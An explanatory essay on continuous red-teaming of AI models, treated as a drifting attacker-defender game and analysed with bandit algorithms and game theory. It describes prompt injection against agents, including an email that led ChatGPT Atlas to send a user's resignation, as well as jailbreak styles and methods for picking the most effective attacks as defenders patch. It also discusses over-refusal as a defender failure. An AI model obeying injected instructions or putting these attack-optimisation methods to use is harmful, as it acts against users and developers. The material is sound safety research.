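# Continuous red-teaming against defenders who update, as a non-stationary game

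## Red-teaming a defender who keeps updating

Red-teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's consent, to find its failures. Armies and computer-security firms used it long before AI developers did. OpenAI has used outside red teams in its major launches since the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal et al., 2024).

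The developer repairs the weaknesses a red team finds, so an attack that worked last month may fail this month. Ahmad and colleagues count this among the limits of red-teaming, because findings from a single exercise may understate the risks of a later version or describe risks that it no longer has. When red-teaming is continuous, attacker and developer play a repeated game that is "non-stationary", meaning that its rewards keep changing, partly because of the players' own earlier moves.

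### Attackers, successes and patches

A red team may consist of the developer's own staff or of outsiders, such as specialists in medicine or law, academic groups, security firms, and entrants in a public prize contest. Some teams write their attacks by hand, others generate them with programs, and many do both, with people writing a first set of prompts that a model uses to generate more. The developer chooses people to suit the system. For the language model GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized natural science, cybersecurity and autonomous behaviour. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it focused more on misinformation and bias in pictures.

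Automated attackers have since become much stronger. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to attack other models. OpenAI used about as much computing power for this training as for the reinforcement learning of its recent production models. On scenarios from a 2025 contest, GPT-Red found more working attacks than human red-teamers had, although its developers caution that people may still think of kinds of attack it would miss.

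GPT-Red mainly does prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the agent acts against its user. An attack succeeds if the agent does a specific bad thing, such as sending private data to a stranger. Against a chatbot, success usually means a jailbreak, an answer that the developer's rules forbid. Success can also be measured in money. *Profit is the Red Team* (2026) pits AI agents against a profit-seeking attacker in bargaining, trade and auctions, and measures how much each side gains. The limits on the attacker matter as much as the goal. GPT-Red may alter only a single tool response or a small set of unprivileged files, and it gets no reward for an attack that breaks those limits.

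The attack success rate, the number usually reported, can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of goals that the attacker reaches at least once in a given number of tries. An attack that works on 5% of attempts reaches its goal about 40% of the time if the attacker has ten independent tries, since 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40. Wallace and colleagues use both measures. In one experiment, they count a test case as broken if at least one attack succeeds within the allowed number of queries. When they compare successive OpenAI models, they average over attempts. They also gave GPT-Red three goals against an AI agent that runs a real vending machine in OpenAI's office, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. GPT-Red reached all three after practising on a simulation. Its success rate by goals was 100%, but this doesn't show how many attempts an attacker without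 the simulation would have needed.

A patch is any change the defender makes in response to findings. The obvious kind is retraining the model, but the defender can also add a filter, change the instructions the model receives, or monitor its actions more closely. In *RvB* (2026), a system for hardening software through repeated rounds of attack and repair, the defending program rewrites the target's source code, and nobody retrains a model.

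A filter that blocks every message blocks every attack, but it also causes over-refusal (the refusal of harmless requests), which makes the product worse. Because a defender could reach any success rate by blocking more messages, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), which also tests the RvB system, tracks how often a patch blocks valid requests or leaves a service unresponsive.

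### One cycle, from attack to renewed attack

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a full cycle the company went through with ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent that reads pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf.

The attack came from a language model trained by reinforcement learning. The attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which simulates how the browser agent would respond and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to revise the draft, repeating the process several times before settling on a final version. In OpenAI's published example, the attacker planted a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email, treated its contents as instructions, and sent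 the user's resignation to the chief executive.

The next step is the report. In an automated loop, this is the record of the successful attack, which goes straight to the people and programs that train the defender. Human red teams need a form. OpenAI typically asks its outside testers for the prompt and output, the category of the problem, a risk level on a fixed scale, and notes on how they chose that level. In *RvB*, a component of the attacking program writes up each successful exploit with the steps to reproduce it, and the defending program receives this write-up and the source code. The quality of the report limits the quality of the patch. A defender who learns only that something failed has little information to work with. Reproduction steps help, but the defender may then block only those exact steps and leave similar attacks unaddressed.

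To patch Atlas, OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the newly found class of attacks, shipped it to all users, and strengthened the safeguards around the model.

When the attack resumes, a developer can bring back the old attacker or let an attacker search afresh. *Profit is the Red Team* took the first approach. It distilled records of past attacks into rules for the target agent, then tested the hardened agent against the attacker that had produced those records. The target's average gain rose sharply and became positive in three of the four games, and in the auctions the attacker's largest wins disappeared. This is good evidence that the rules work against the strategies they were drawn from, but weaker evidence that they would work against an attacker with time to look for new ones.

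Wallace and colleagues took the second course, at least in part. They used GPT-Red to attack each OpenAI model from GPT-5.3 onward in the same contest scenarios, and let it query the model and revise its attacks. GPT-Red's success rate fell with every release, to below 4% for GPT-5.6. OpenAI gave no comparable before-and-after figure for the Atlas update.

### The loop as a game

Suppose the red team sorts its attacks into families by technique. At attempt *t* it picks a family *a* and succeeds with probability μ_t(a). The defender sees some or all of the findings and changes these probabilities. Drift is the change in a family's success probability over time.

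If μ never changed, this would be the classic bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines, or arms, with unknown odds and learns about a machine only by playing it. In red-teaming, each attack family is an arm. Trying one family gives no information about the others, and with drift, even earlier results for the chosen family go out of date. Treating a family as a single number is a simplification, because attacks within a family vary, as do the goals they serve.

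In a small example, four families, A to D, start with success probabilities of 0.60, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10. The attacker makes 200 attempts per cycle for five cycles. After each of the first four cycles, the defender patches the most successful family, lowering its success probability to 0.05. Suppose the attacker always knows the best family and uses it for every attempt.

| | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 | Cycle 4 | Cycle 5 |
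|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Family B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Family C | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Family D | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Expected successes | 120 | 80 | 40 | 20 | 10 |

The total is 270. Real attackers do not know the table, and regret measures what their ignorance costs them. Dynamic regret is the reward lost compared with choosing the best option at every moment:

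dynamic regret = the sum over all attempts of [ max_a μ_t(a) − μ_t(a_t) ],

where a_t is the family that the attacker actually chose. Someone who stays with family A throughout collects 120 successes and then four times 10, or 160, for a dynamic regret of 110. Someone who spreads the attempts evenly over all four families collects 145, for a regret of 125. An older and more lenient yardstick compares the attacker with the best single family in hindsight. In the example that is B, surprisingly, because B stays open for two cycles and earns 80 + 80 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 190. Bandit algorithms are rules for keeping regret low while the attacker is still learning the odds.

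The other two terms, best response and equilibrium, come from game theory. A best response is the strategy that gives a player the best result against a given strategy of the opponent. If the defender never patches, the attacker's best response is to use family A forever, and the defender's best response to that is to patch A. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The example settles in the fifth cycle, when all four families stand at 0.05. The attacker then has no reason to prefer one family to another, and if patches can't go below 0.05, the defender has nothing left to do.

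Measured success has by then fallen from 60% to 5%, but the system may not be twelve times safer, because the table lists only the families that the red team knew about. If the team missed a fifth family that works 30% of the time, and no patch has affected it, an outsider who knows it can expect 60 successes in 200 attempts in the fifth cycle, the same as in the first.

### Why the odds move

The table shows when the odds change and leaves out why. There are three quite different reasons.

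Some drift comes from scheduled releases, which developers make on their own timetable regardless of what the red team is doing. Old findings lapse as a result. Ahmad and colleagues warn that testing an early version can be wasted effort, since added safeguards or improved capabilities may make the results obsolete before launch. Scheduled drift can also help attackers. A release that lets an agent read email or run code gives them new places to hide instructions, which raises some values of μ.

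Other drift is a response to findings, as with the Atlas update. Wallace and colleagues saw the same pattern, but faster, when they trained an attacker and a defender together. The attacker would find a strategy and its success rate would rise, then dip as the defender learned to resist, until the attacker found another strategy.

Drift can also be strategic, when a defender anticipates the attacker and acts before there are findings to react to. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models such a defender as the leader in a Stackelberg game, in which the leader moves first and the other player responds after seeing the move. The defender decides how much to invest in discovering flaws before a compromise and how much in repairs afterwards, taking into account the attacker's likely response.

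A strategy's value depends on whether the defender follows a fixed schedule or reacts to attacks. If the defender patches A, B, C and D in that order on fixed dates, an attacker who uses only family B scores 190. If the defender instead patches whatever has just succeeded, B's success rate falls to 0.05 after the first cycle and the same attacker scores 80 plus four times 10, or 120. B looked best in hindsight only because someone else's attacks on A were drawing the first patch. Policy regret, a further variant, corrects for this by counting how the opponent would have reacted to the alternative. A defender can also guess where the attacker will turn next. Against an attacker who always knows the best family, this defender patches A and B together after the first cycle, before B has produced any findings, then C, then D. The attacker's successes run 120, 40, 20, 10 and 10, a total of 200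 instead of 270.

Real defenders mix all of these kinds of drift. OpenAI used successively stronger predecessors of GPT-Red in training each production model since GPT-5.2, so each of those releases followed a product timetable and also included patches for what the attacker had found. A red team whose success rate halves after a release usually cannot tell from the rate alone which kind of drift caused the drop.

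### What the attacker is for

So far the attacker's score has been the number of successes. Whether that is the right score depends on why anyone runs the loop.

If the purpose is to find flaws and fix them, most of those 270 successes add little, because the first few with family A already show the developer that A works. For this purpose, the attacker who spreads attempts evenly does better than the one with perfect knowledge. Making 50 attempts on each family in the first cycle can be expected to yield 30, 20, 10 and 5 successes, and the chance of no success with the weakest family is about half a percent. The developer will almost certainly learn of all four flaws after one cycle, even though this attacker ends up with barely half as many successes as the one with perfect knowledge. Wallace and colleagues want an attacker that produces varied attacks even for a single goal, because a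 defender trained on one style learns to resist only that style.

When the goal is instead to measure whether a new version is harder to break than the last, the attacker's skill and effort should stay the same from one test to the next. If the attacker improves between versions, a safer system can look worse. Developers also have to keep the test separate from the training. In preparing GPT-5.6, OpenAI sorted a set of GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained the model on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for evaluation. Human red-teamers' findings can also be used for measurement. OpenAI has used prompts from its red teams as seeds for automated tests that it can easily rerun on later systems.

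Red-teaming can also aim to find out what real attackers would achieve. For that, the red team should have an outsider's knowledge, budget and aims. OpenAI does something similar when it feeds techniques it has observed in actual attacks into its loop.

The Atlas attacker reads the agent's private reasoning, which OpenAI hides from users, and GPT-Red often sees how likely the defender was to produce each piece of its answer. OpenAI treats such access as an advantage, and it surely is one for finding flaws before anyone else does, but it makes the attacker's success rate a poor estimate of an outsider's. The contest scenarios have a similar bias because they leave out protections outside the model, and Wallace and colleagues note that real attackers would succeed less often. Outsiders also gain by keeping a working attack quiet, whereas a red team's job is to report it.

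### Is the game zero-sum?

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Attack and defence look like an obvious example, and modelling them this way is appealing in large part because it permits a proof of safety.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give the proof in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. In their method, Self-RedTeam, one language model plays both attacker and defender. In the theoretical version of the game, the attacker sends a prompt, the defender replies, and a reward model, a program that grades answers, scores the exchange between −1 and 1. An unsafe reply scores −1 and a safe one scores zero or more. The defender tries to raise the score and the attacker tries to lower it. They prove that at a Nash equilibrium, the standard form of the equilibrium described above, the defender gives a safe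 reply to every possible prompt.

Suppose some prompt still drew an unsafe reply at equilibrium. The attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the score at −1. The attacker's equilibrium strategy must do at least as well for the attacker, so the equilibrium score would also be −1. But the defender could always refuse to answer, and the proof assumes that a bare refusal is safe and scores zero. Since refusing would improve the score, the defender was not playing a best response, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

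The theorem depends on that refusal. Suppose that for one prompt, no reply scores better than a refusal. Then an attacker who always sends that prompt and a defender who refuses everything are also in equilibrium, because the attacker gets zero whatever it sends and the defender cannot beat zero on the only prompt it receives. Every reply is safe, but the model is useless. To counter this, Liu and colleagues mix harmless requests into training and let the attacker score when the defender refuses one. The theorem also defines "safe" by the reward model's score, so it doesn't cover attacks that fool the reward model. And it describes only the equilibrium, which Liu and colleagues say is hard to reach exactly in practice.

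Wen, He and colleagues (2026), whose related method *MAGIC* uses separate attacker and defender models, object that the guarantee holds only on average. Language models choose their replies partly at random, so a defender might answer a prompt unsafely one time in ten, scoring −1, and otherwise give a reply worth 0.5. Its average on that prompt is still 0.35, well above zero. A Nash equilibrium can allow this on prompts that the attacker never sends. Wen and colleagues use a stricter notion, subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must respond as well as possible to every prompt, even those the attacker never sends. If a safe fallback is always available, every reply the defender might give is then safe. They concede that computing such an equilibrium exactly is generally intractable for large language models, so they approximate it by training the two sides in turn.

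Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, reject the zero-sum premise. In their method, AdvGame, the defender should comply with harmless requests and deflect harmful ones by offering safe, related information. If the attacker received the opposite of the defender's score, it could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither compliance nor a good deflection. This would teach the defender little, and hardly any real attacker wants it. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker when the defender confuses the two categories, by complying with a harmful request or deflecting a harmless one. Gibberish still lowers the defender's score but earns the attacker nothing.

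AdvGame also has an equilibrium, and a unique one, because the method penalises each model for moving away from its starting point. The same penalty rules out a guarantee about every reply, since any reply the starting model could have written keeps some probability. Self-RedTeam and MAGIC use a similar penalty in training, so their theorems describe a simpler game than the one used in training. Their training rewards also do not sum exactly to zero, because both methods give the attacker extra reward for a correctly formatted answer.

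Paulus and colleagues seem to have the better case on the narrow question. The conflict over a single harmful answer is close to zero-sum, and the theorem is sound for that conflict. Once the defender also has to be useful, some outcomes hurt it without helping anyone. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* calls RvB a zero-sum game, but the blocked requests it counts are a loss to the defender that benefits the attacker only if the attacker wants the service down. Experiments have not settled the matter. In the comparison by Paulus and colleagues, AdvGame's models resisted most attacks better than Self-RedTeam's, but the two methods also differ in how they grade answers and in whether attacker and defender share one model.

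The rewards OpenAI uses with GPT-Red depend on the task. They are often symmetric when a user's message tries to override the developer's instructions and a program can check who won. In most other settings they are asymmetric, and the attacker is rewarded for a successful attack while the defender is rewarded for completing its assigned task. If the defender ignores an injected command but then botches the user's spreadsheet, neither side earns a reward.

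## Choosing attacks when success rates drift

Bandit algorithms determine how many attempts an attacker uses to learn each attack family's success rate. The best-known ones assume that these rates never change, and the variants built for drift differ mainly in how they discard old results. Below, K is the number of attack families and T is the total number of attempts. In the running example, K = 4 and T = 1,000.

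### The upper-confidence rule

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, introduced UCB1, the usual starting point for fixed odds. The letters stand for "upper confidence bound". The attacker tries every family once. Before each later attempt, it computes an index for every family and picks the family with the highest:

index = share of the family's past attempts that succeeded + √(2 ln n / n_a)

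Here n is the number of attempts so far and n_a is the number that used family *a*. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as the attacker tries the family and grows slowly while the attacker tries others, so UCB1 keeps retrying weak families, but less and less often.

A family's gap is the difference between its success probability and that of the best family. If success probabilities stay fixed, the expected regret of UCB1 after n attempts is at most 8 ln n times the sum of 1/gap over the inferior families, plus a small constant. No rule can improve on logarithmic growth, but the factor multiplying ln n is large. In the running example without any patches, the bound is about 530 after 1,000 attempts, which is uninformative because an attacker who chose the weakest family every time would lose only 500 successes. The bound becomes useful by 100,000 attempts, when it is about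 880 out of 60,000 possible successes.

UCB1 responds poorly to patches because its index averages over all past attempts. Suppose every attack family succeeds at exactly its expected rate. UCB1 then makes about 119 of its first 200 attempts on family A, and 71 of them succeed. When the defender patches A, its average success rate is still 60%, and it falls only as further attempts fail. UCB1 makes another 54 attempts on A in the second cycle, and about three succeed.

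| Expected successes | Attacker who knows the best family | UCB1 | UCB1 with its record wiped at each patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle 1 | 120 | 94 | 94 |
| Cycle 2 | 80 | 50 | 55 |
| Cycle 3 | 40 | 19 | 24 |
| Cycle 4 | 20 | 12 | 13 |
| Cycle 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 270 | 185 | 196 |

Old successes account for only 11 of the 85 successes that UCB1 loses. Most of the loss comes from ordinary exploration, since 200 attempts are few for telling four families apart. In longer cycles, old successes account for most of the loss, because a longer record of success takes more failures to outweigh. With 2,000 attempts per cycle, UCB1 would collect about 500 successes in the second cycle, compared with 710 if its record were wiped and 800 for an attacker who knows the best family.

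### Discounts and sliding windows

The obvious fix is to forget old results gradually. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008) analyses two ways to do this. Discounted UCB multiplies the weight of every old result by a factor slightly below 1 at each new attempt. With a factor of 0.99, a result from 100 attempts ago counts about 37% as much as a new one. Sliding-window UCB counts only the last τ attempts, all equally. Both rules also base the uncertainty bonus on only the results they still count, weighted the same way, so an attack family that hasn't been tried recently becomes uncertain again and the attacker has to retest it.

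When the odds change abruptly a limited number of times and the attacker tunes both rules to that number, their regret comes close to the best achievable, which grows roughly with √T. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) reports that in the original simulations the sliding window did slightly better than the discount, and both did far better than plain UCB1.

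Garivier and Moulines also proved that any rule with logarithmic regret under fixed odds, such as UCB1, must have regret of at least order T/ln T, which is almost proportional to T, on some problem with changing odds. This is because a rule that keeps its regret logarithmic can try a clearly inferior family only about ln T times in the whole campaign. The pauses between those tries are around T/ln T attempts long, and if the family improves at the start of a pause, the attacker misses the improvement until the pause ends.

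How long should the window be? Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2019), in *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity*, studied a more general problem in which options share features. If the only feature is which family an attack belongs to, their bound on the regret of a window of length w is of order

w · V_T + K · T / √w

where V_T, the variation budget, is an upper limit on the total drift. A long window lets in stale results, which is the cost on the left, and a short one leaves the estimates noisy. Their recommended length for the running example, where V_T is 1.10, is about 236 attempts. That is longer than a patch cycle, so the window would nearly always contain some results from before the last patch. A window of 100 would clear them out within half a cycle. But with so few results the bonuses stay large, and with UCB1's bonus the attacker would settle at only about 52 attempts in every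 100 on family A, even while A was far ahead.

### Restarting when the results change

As a compromise, the attacker can keep its full record while recent results agree with older ones, and wipe it when a detector finds a difference too large to attribute to chance.

This works well for a large patch on a family that the attacker uses heavily. While A still succeeds 60% of the time, the probability of ten failures in a row is about 1 in 10,000. After the patch, it is 60%. The attacker will usually notice the change within a few dozen attempts. Small changes are much harder to detect. Detecting a drop in family D's success rate from 0.10 to 0.05, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detection, takes roughly 240 attempts on D alone, more than the attacker makes in a whole cycle. A detector also can't pick up changes in families that the attacker has stopped trying.

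An in-house red team often doesn't need a detector, because it knows when a new version ships and can clear its record that day. An outsider needs one if updates are silent. Even an in-house team may want to keep part of its record, since after a release that fixes a weakness to one family of attacks, most of what the team knows about the others still holds.

### Exp3 and Exp3.S

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, dropped all assumptions about how rewards come about. In their basic setting, an adversary writes down every reward in advance, in any pattern it likes. If the adversary knows the attacker's rule and the rule is deterministic, it can place a failure wherever the attacker will try next. Their algorithm, Exp3, therefore chooses at random:

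1. Give every family a weight of 1.
2. Choose family *a* with probability p_a = (1 − γ) × (*a*'s share of the total weight) + γ/K, where γ is a small number that keeps every family in play.
3. Divide the reward by p_a, to get the family's credit.
4. Multiply the family's weight by exp(γ × credit / K), and return to step 2.

Dividing each success by the probability that the attacker tries that attack family corrects for how rarely some families are tried. If the attacker tries a family a tenth of the time, each success earns that family a credit of 10. On average, each family's total credit then equals what it would have earned if the attacker had used it every time.

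Exp3's guarantee compares it with the best single family in hindsight, which in the running example is B, with 190 successes. On average, Exp3 falls short of that family by at most 2.63 √(g K ln K) successes, where g is an upper limit, set beforehand, on the best family's successes. If the attacker knew to set g = 190, the average shortfall would be at most about 85. That guarantees an average of about 105 successes, fewer than the 145 from spreading the attempts evenly. With the safe choice of g = 1,000, the shortfall could be as large as 196, more than B's total, so the bound doesn't guarantee any successes.

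Exp3 also accumulates credits from the start, so old successes bias its choices as they do UCB1's. After the first cycle, A has an average credit of 120 and B has 80. In the second cycle, B gains 0.40 per attempt and A only 0.05, so B needs 114 attempts to catch up. C enters the third cycle 80 behind B and gains on it by 0.15 per attempt, so it would need 533 attempts to catch up, but the cycle has only 200. Exp3 therefore favours A and B throughout the third cycle, even though the defender has already patched both and C is then the best family.

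Exp3.S, a variant by Auer and colleagues, adds a small share of the total weight to every family after each attempt. No family can then sink so low that it takes forever to climb back. With this change the algorithm can compete with any sequence of choices that switches families a limited number of times. If the sequence consists of at most S unbroken stretches and the attacker sets S beforehand, the expected regret is at most

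2.62 √( K T (S ln(KT) + e) )

The best sequence in the running example has four stretches: A, B, C, and then D for the last two cycles. The bound is about 990, but the sequence earns only 270 successes. If every cycle were 100 times as long, the bound would be about 12,200 and the sequence would earn 27,000.

### How much regret is unavoidable

Counting switches ignores the size of each change. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) limits total movement instead. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi take the largest change in any family's success probability at each attempt, add these up over the campaign, and require the sum to stay within the variation budget V_T. The four patches in the running example use 0.55 + 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 1.10. One large patch can use as much of the budget as many small ones, and the drift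 may come in jumps or gradually.

Their main result is that the best achievable dynamic regret, in the worst case, is of order

(K V_T)^(1/3) · T^(2/3)

A hypothetical campaign divided into batches shows why no rule can do better. In each batch, one family succeeds slightly more often than the rest. That family is drawn afresh at random for each batch, so nothing the attacker learns in one batch helps in another. The advantage is so small that the attacker can barely identify the better family before the batch ends. With the running example's K, T and V_T, each batch lasts about 149 attempts, and the better family succeeds 66% of the time while the others succeed 50%. Shorter batches would leave the attacker less time, but they would require more frequent draws, so the budget would allow only a smaller advantage.

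A simple rule, Rexp3, achieves this order up to a factor that depends only weakly on the number of families. It runs Exp3 for a fixed number of attempts, discards everything, and starts again, without ever looking for evidence of a change. The batch length is

(K ln K)^(1/3) · (T / V_T)^(2/3)

or about 166 attempts in the running example. Long batches lose reward because the best family changes within them, and short ones because the attacker keeps relearning the odds. Besbes and colleagues simulated the rule with two families and a fixed budget. The regret grew roughly as T^0.70, close to the predicted T^0.67.

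For the running example, the formula gives a regret of order 164 before constants, against a best possible score of 270. With the constants from the proof, the unavoidable regret is about 20, and Rexp3 guarantees a regret of at most about 2,170, eight times the best possible score. Some of this is slack in the last line of the proof. One step earlier, the bound is about 925, of which 560 comes from relearning and 365 from drift within batches. If the defender made the same four patches but every cycle were longer, the published guarantee would drop below the best possible score only at around 520,000 attempts.

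An automated attacker may reach such numbers, but a human team won't. At ordinary budgets, the formula is more useful for showing how regret scales. Multiplying either the drift or the number of families by eight doubles the worst-case regret. The worst case is also quite different from patching. In the proof, the best family changes at random and by a small amount, whereas a patch usually causes a large drop in the success rate of a family the attacker was using, which is the easiest kind of change to notice.

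### When nobody knows the drift in advance

Rexp3 needs V_T to set its batch length, but no red team knows beforehand how much future patches will change its attacks' success rates. Wang (2022) points out in *On Adaptivity in Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization With Bandit Feedback* that a wrong value can make the regret proportional to T. The difficulty arises because a red team learns only about the attack it tried. According to *Adversarial Bandits Against Arbitrary Strategies* (2022), if a player learned every option's reward after each round, known algorithms would achieve near-optimal regret without being told the number of switches.

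Cheung and colleagues divide the campaign into blocks, run sliding-window UCB within each block, and use a second bandit algorithm, Exp3, to choose the next block's window length from the rewards so far. This raises the regret from order T^(2/3) to order T^(3/4).

Auer, Gajane and Ortner showed in 2019 that an attacker can do without advance knowledge at almost no cost in the order of the regret, when drift consists of a number of separate changes. Their algorithm drops families that have proved inferior but keeps testing them at random moments. It starts afresh when a test shows that something has changed. Wei and Luo (2021) reached the T^(2/3) order for a variation budget that nobody announces. As Wang restates their method, it works on several time scales at once. Within a block of, say, 256 attempts, the algorithm schedules fresh copies of a UCB-like rule at random, some lasting 128 attempts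 and others 16 or fewer, and whenever several copies overlap the shortest one plays. Two tests run alongside:

- If a finished copy earned clearly more than the lowest optimistic estimate so far, some family must have improved.
- If actual rewards fall clearly below the optimistic estimates, the odds have worsened.

Either result triggers a full restart. The short copies matter because they have no record of which attack families used to do poorly, so they will try one that the main run has stopped choosing.

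With the constants in Wang's statement, a copy "clearly" beats the estimate in a campaign of 1,000 attempts only if the margin is more than 18, even if the base rule learns as fast as 1/√t. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the test for improvement could never trigger in the running example. A red team that wants to use the idea has to choose much smaller margins, which the proof doesn't cover.

Suk and Kpotufe (2022) narrowed the definition of a shift, counting one only when every attack family has incurred substantial regret at some point since the last shift. Patching a family that was already a poor choice does not affect their regret bound. This definition suits red-teaming because a release may change dozens of success rates without changing which attack is best.

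### The cost of watching neglected families

Much of the difficulty so far comes from noise, since a single success or failure reveals little about the odds. Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, asked what remains when the noise is small or absent. Let Q be an upper limit on total noise, found by taking the largest reward variance of any family at each attempt and adding these up. If the attacker knows both Q and V_T, the best achievable regret is, within a logarithmic factor, of the order of

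K + √(KQ) + (K Q V_T T)^(1/3) + √(KT) · min(V_T, √V_T)

or T, if that is smaller. The running example has a Q of about 156, and the four parts come to roughly 4, 25, 88 and 66. The 4 is for trying each family once. The 25 and the 88 are the costs of learning the odds through noise, and of relearning them as they drift. The remaining 66 has no Q in it. It is the cost of monitoring. A family that was inferior can become the best one without any change in the results of the family in use, and the attacker finds out only by trying it.

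A better grader, or a reward that averages many runs of the same attack, reduces Q but not the need to keep retesting attacks that have stopped working. A small, known drift budget reduces that need. For example, if the total drift can't exceed 0.1, then after one noise-free measurement of each family the attacker can permanently drop any that lies more than 0.2 below the best. In the running example the budget exceeds 1, so the attacker can't rule anything out.

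Zhang also put a price on not knowing the budget. Take noise-free rewards and at most one hidden improvement, which would lift a neglected family above the current best by a known amount g. An attacker can decide how much reward, r, it is willing to lose to checks if nothing ever changes. The worst-case regret if something does change is then of order

g √((K−1)T) + g² (K−1) T / (r + g(K−1))

with a ceiling of gT. With K = 4, T = 1,000 and g = 0.3, an attacker who gives up one success' worth of reward to checks risks a loss of around 158, before constants. Giving up ten brings the risk down to about 41. Across all drift budgets, a rule that has to cope without knowing the budget can do worse than one that knows it by a factor of order (T/K)^(1/4), or about four here. The general problem, with a little noise and an unknown budget, is still open.

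A developer may be able to handle drift without a bandit algorithm. An attacker with few attempts has to weigh every retest against trying a new attack, but a developer can rerun old attacks automatically after every release, as OpenAI does with prompts from its red teams, and save the red team's attempts for other things.

### Rotting bandits: when odds only fall

If patches only ever lower success rates, monitoring is unnecessary, because a family whose success rate is below another's current rate can't rise above that level. Total drift, V_T, also can't exceed the number of families, K, however long the loop runs, because each family's success rate can fall by at most 1 in total.

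Levine, Crammer and Mannor named this kind of problem in *Rotting Bandits* (2017). In their model, a family's success rate falls with the number of times the attacker has used it. Success rates can also fall over time, whether or not anyone uses the attack. If only use causes the decay, the attacker can save a good attack for later without it losing value, but if time causes it, the attacker should use the attack while it still works.

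Levine and colleagues used a sliding average and achieved regret of order T^(2/3). Seznec, Locatelli and colleagues then showed in 2019 that falling success rates are hardly harder to handle than fixed ones, with regret of order √(KT) up to logarithms. A follow-up by Seznec, Ménard and colleagues in 2020 handles decay from use and decay from time with one algorithm, which works without being told which kind is present. For each family, it computes an upper confidence bound from the last result, the last two, the last three and so on, and uses the lowest. If success rates can only fall, the average of any stretch of past results is, apart from noise, at least as high as the current rate, so all these bounds are valid and the lowest is the most informative.

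After the first patch, for example, family A has 119 old attempts on record and 40 new ones. With UCB1's bonus, its index is about 0.72 over the full record and 0.57 over the last 40 attempts. The algorithm uses 0.57, so it switches to another family sooner. It gets the benefit of a short window after a patch and a long record at other times, without anyone having to choose a window length.

Patches made in response to findings loosely resemble decay from use, because a family loses its value after the red team has used it and reported the result. In the model, however, a family wears out with every use, successful or not, while a real defender reacts to successes, often after a delay, and the success rate then collapses suddenly. A patch for one family may also weaken related families that nobody has tried, which the use-based model rules out. Scheduled releases look more like decay from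 time. Real loops contain both kinds of decay, so the algorithm that handles either is the most natural choice of those described here, at least over stretches in which nothing gets easier to attack. When use causes the decay, though, the table of odds depends on the attacker's own choices, so ordinary dynamic regret is no longer the right measure. Policy regret takes this dependence into account.

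The model fails when a patched attack starts working again. Retraining can undo an earlier repair, a developer can loosen a filter that refused too many harmless requests, and a new tool can make an old technique effective again. The average over past failures then underestimates the current success rate, and taking the lowest of many bounds makes the underestimate as large as possible. UCB1 has a milder version of the problem. Suppose the attacker has tried a patched family 500 times, with a success rate of 5%, and is now using another family that works 30% of the time. If the patched family's success rate returns to 60%, UCB1 will not try it again until the family's bonus reaches 0.25, which takes about six million attempts in total.

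Seznec and colleagues stress that their result depends on odds never rising, since earlier work had shown that no algorithm can match it if odds can rise. A practical compromise is to treat odds as falling between releases and to retest every family after each release, including those that seemed to have stopped working. For the four families of the running example, ten attempts each would take 40 of the 200 attempts in a cycle. Ten attempts would almost certainly detect that a family's success rate had returned to 60%, but would quite often miss a return to 10%.

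### Two bandit systems for red-teaming

Researchers have begun to use bandits to direct automated attacks on language models. In *Red-Bandit*, Ziakas, Loo and colleagues (2025) use ten arms, one for each style of attack, such as slang, role play or historical scenarios. For each style, they trained a small add-on that makes a language model rewrite harmful requests in that style. During an attack, the bandit picks a style for each attempt and receives a reward if a safety classifier labels the target's answer unsafe. They tried UCB and a simpler rule that picks the style with the best record 90% of the time and a random one otherwise.

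With ten tries per goal, the UCB version reached 93% of its goals against GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, compared with 82% for the strongest rival method. With one try per goal, it reached 30%, compared with 48% for the rival, as one would expect of a method that spends early attempts on learning. The test set had 104 goals, so ten tries each make about 1,000 attempts, the same scale as the running example. These rates probably overstate the success of all the methods, because the test counted any answer without a typical refusal phrase from a list as a success.

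To see how much of this is due to the bandit, Ziakas and colleagues tested the parts separately against Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with one try per goal. Untrained attackers with randomly chosen styles succeeded 38.5% of the time, and the bandit raised this to 50.9%. With trained attackers, the bandit raised success only from 55.8% to 58.7%, since choosing among styles matters less once every style works fairly well.

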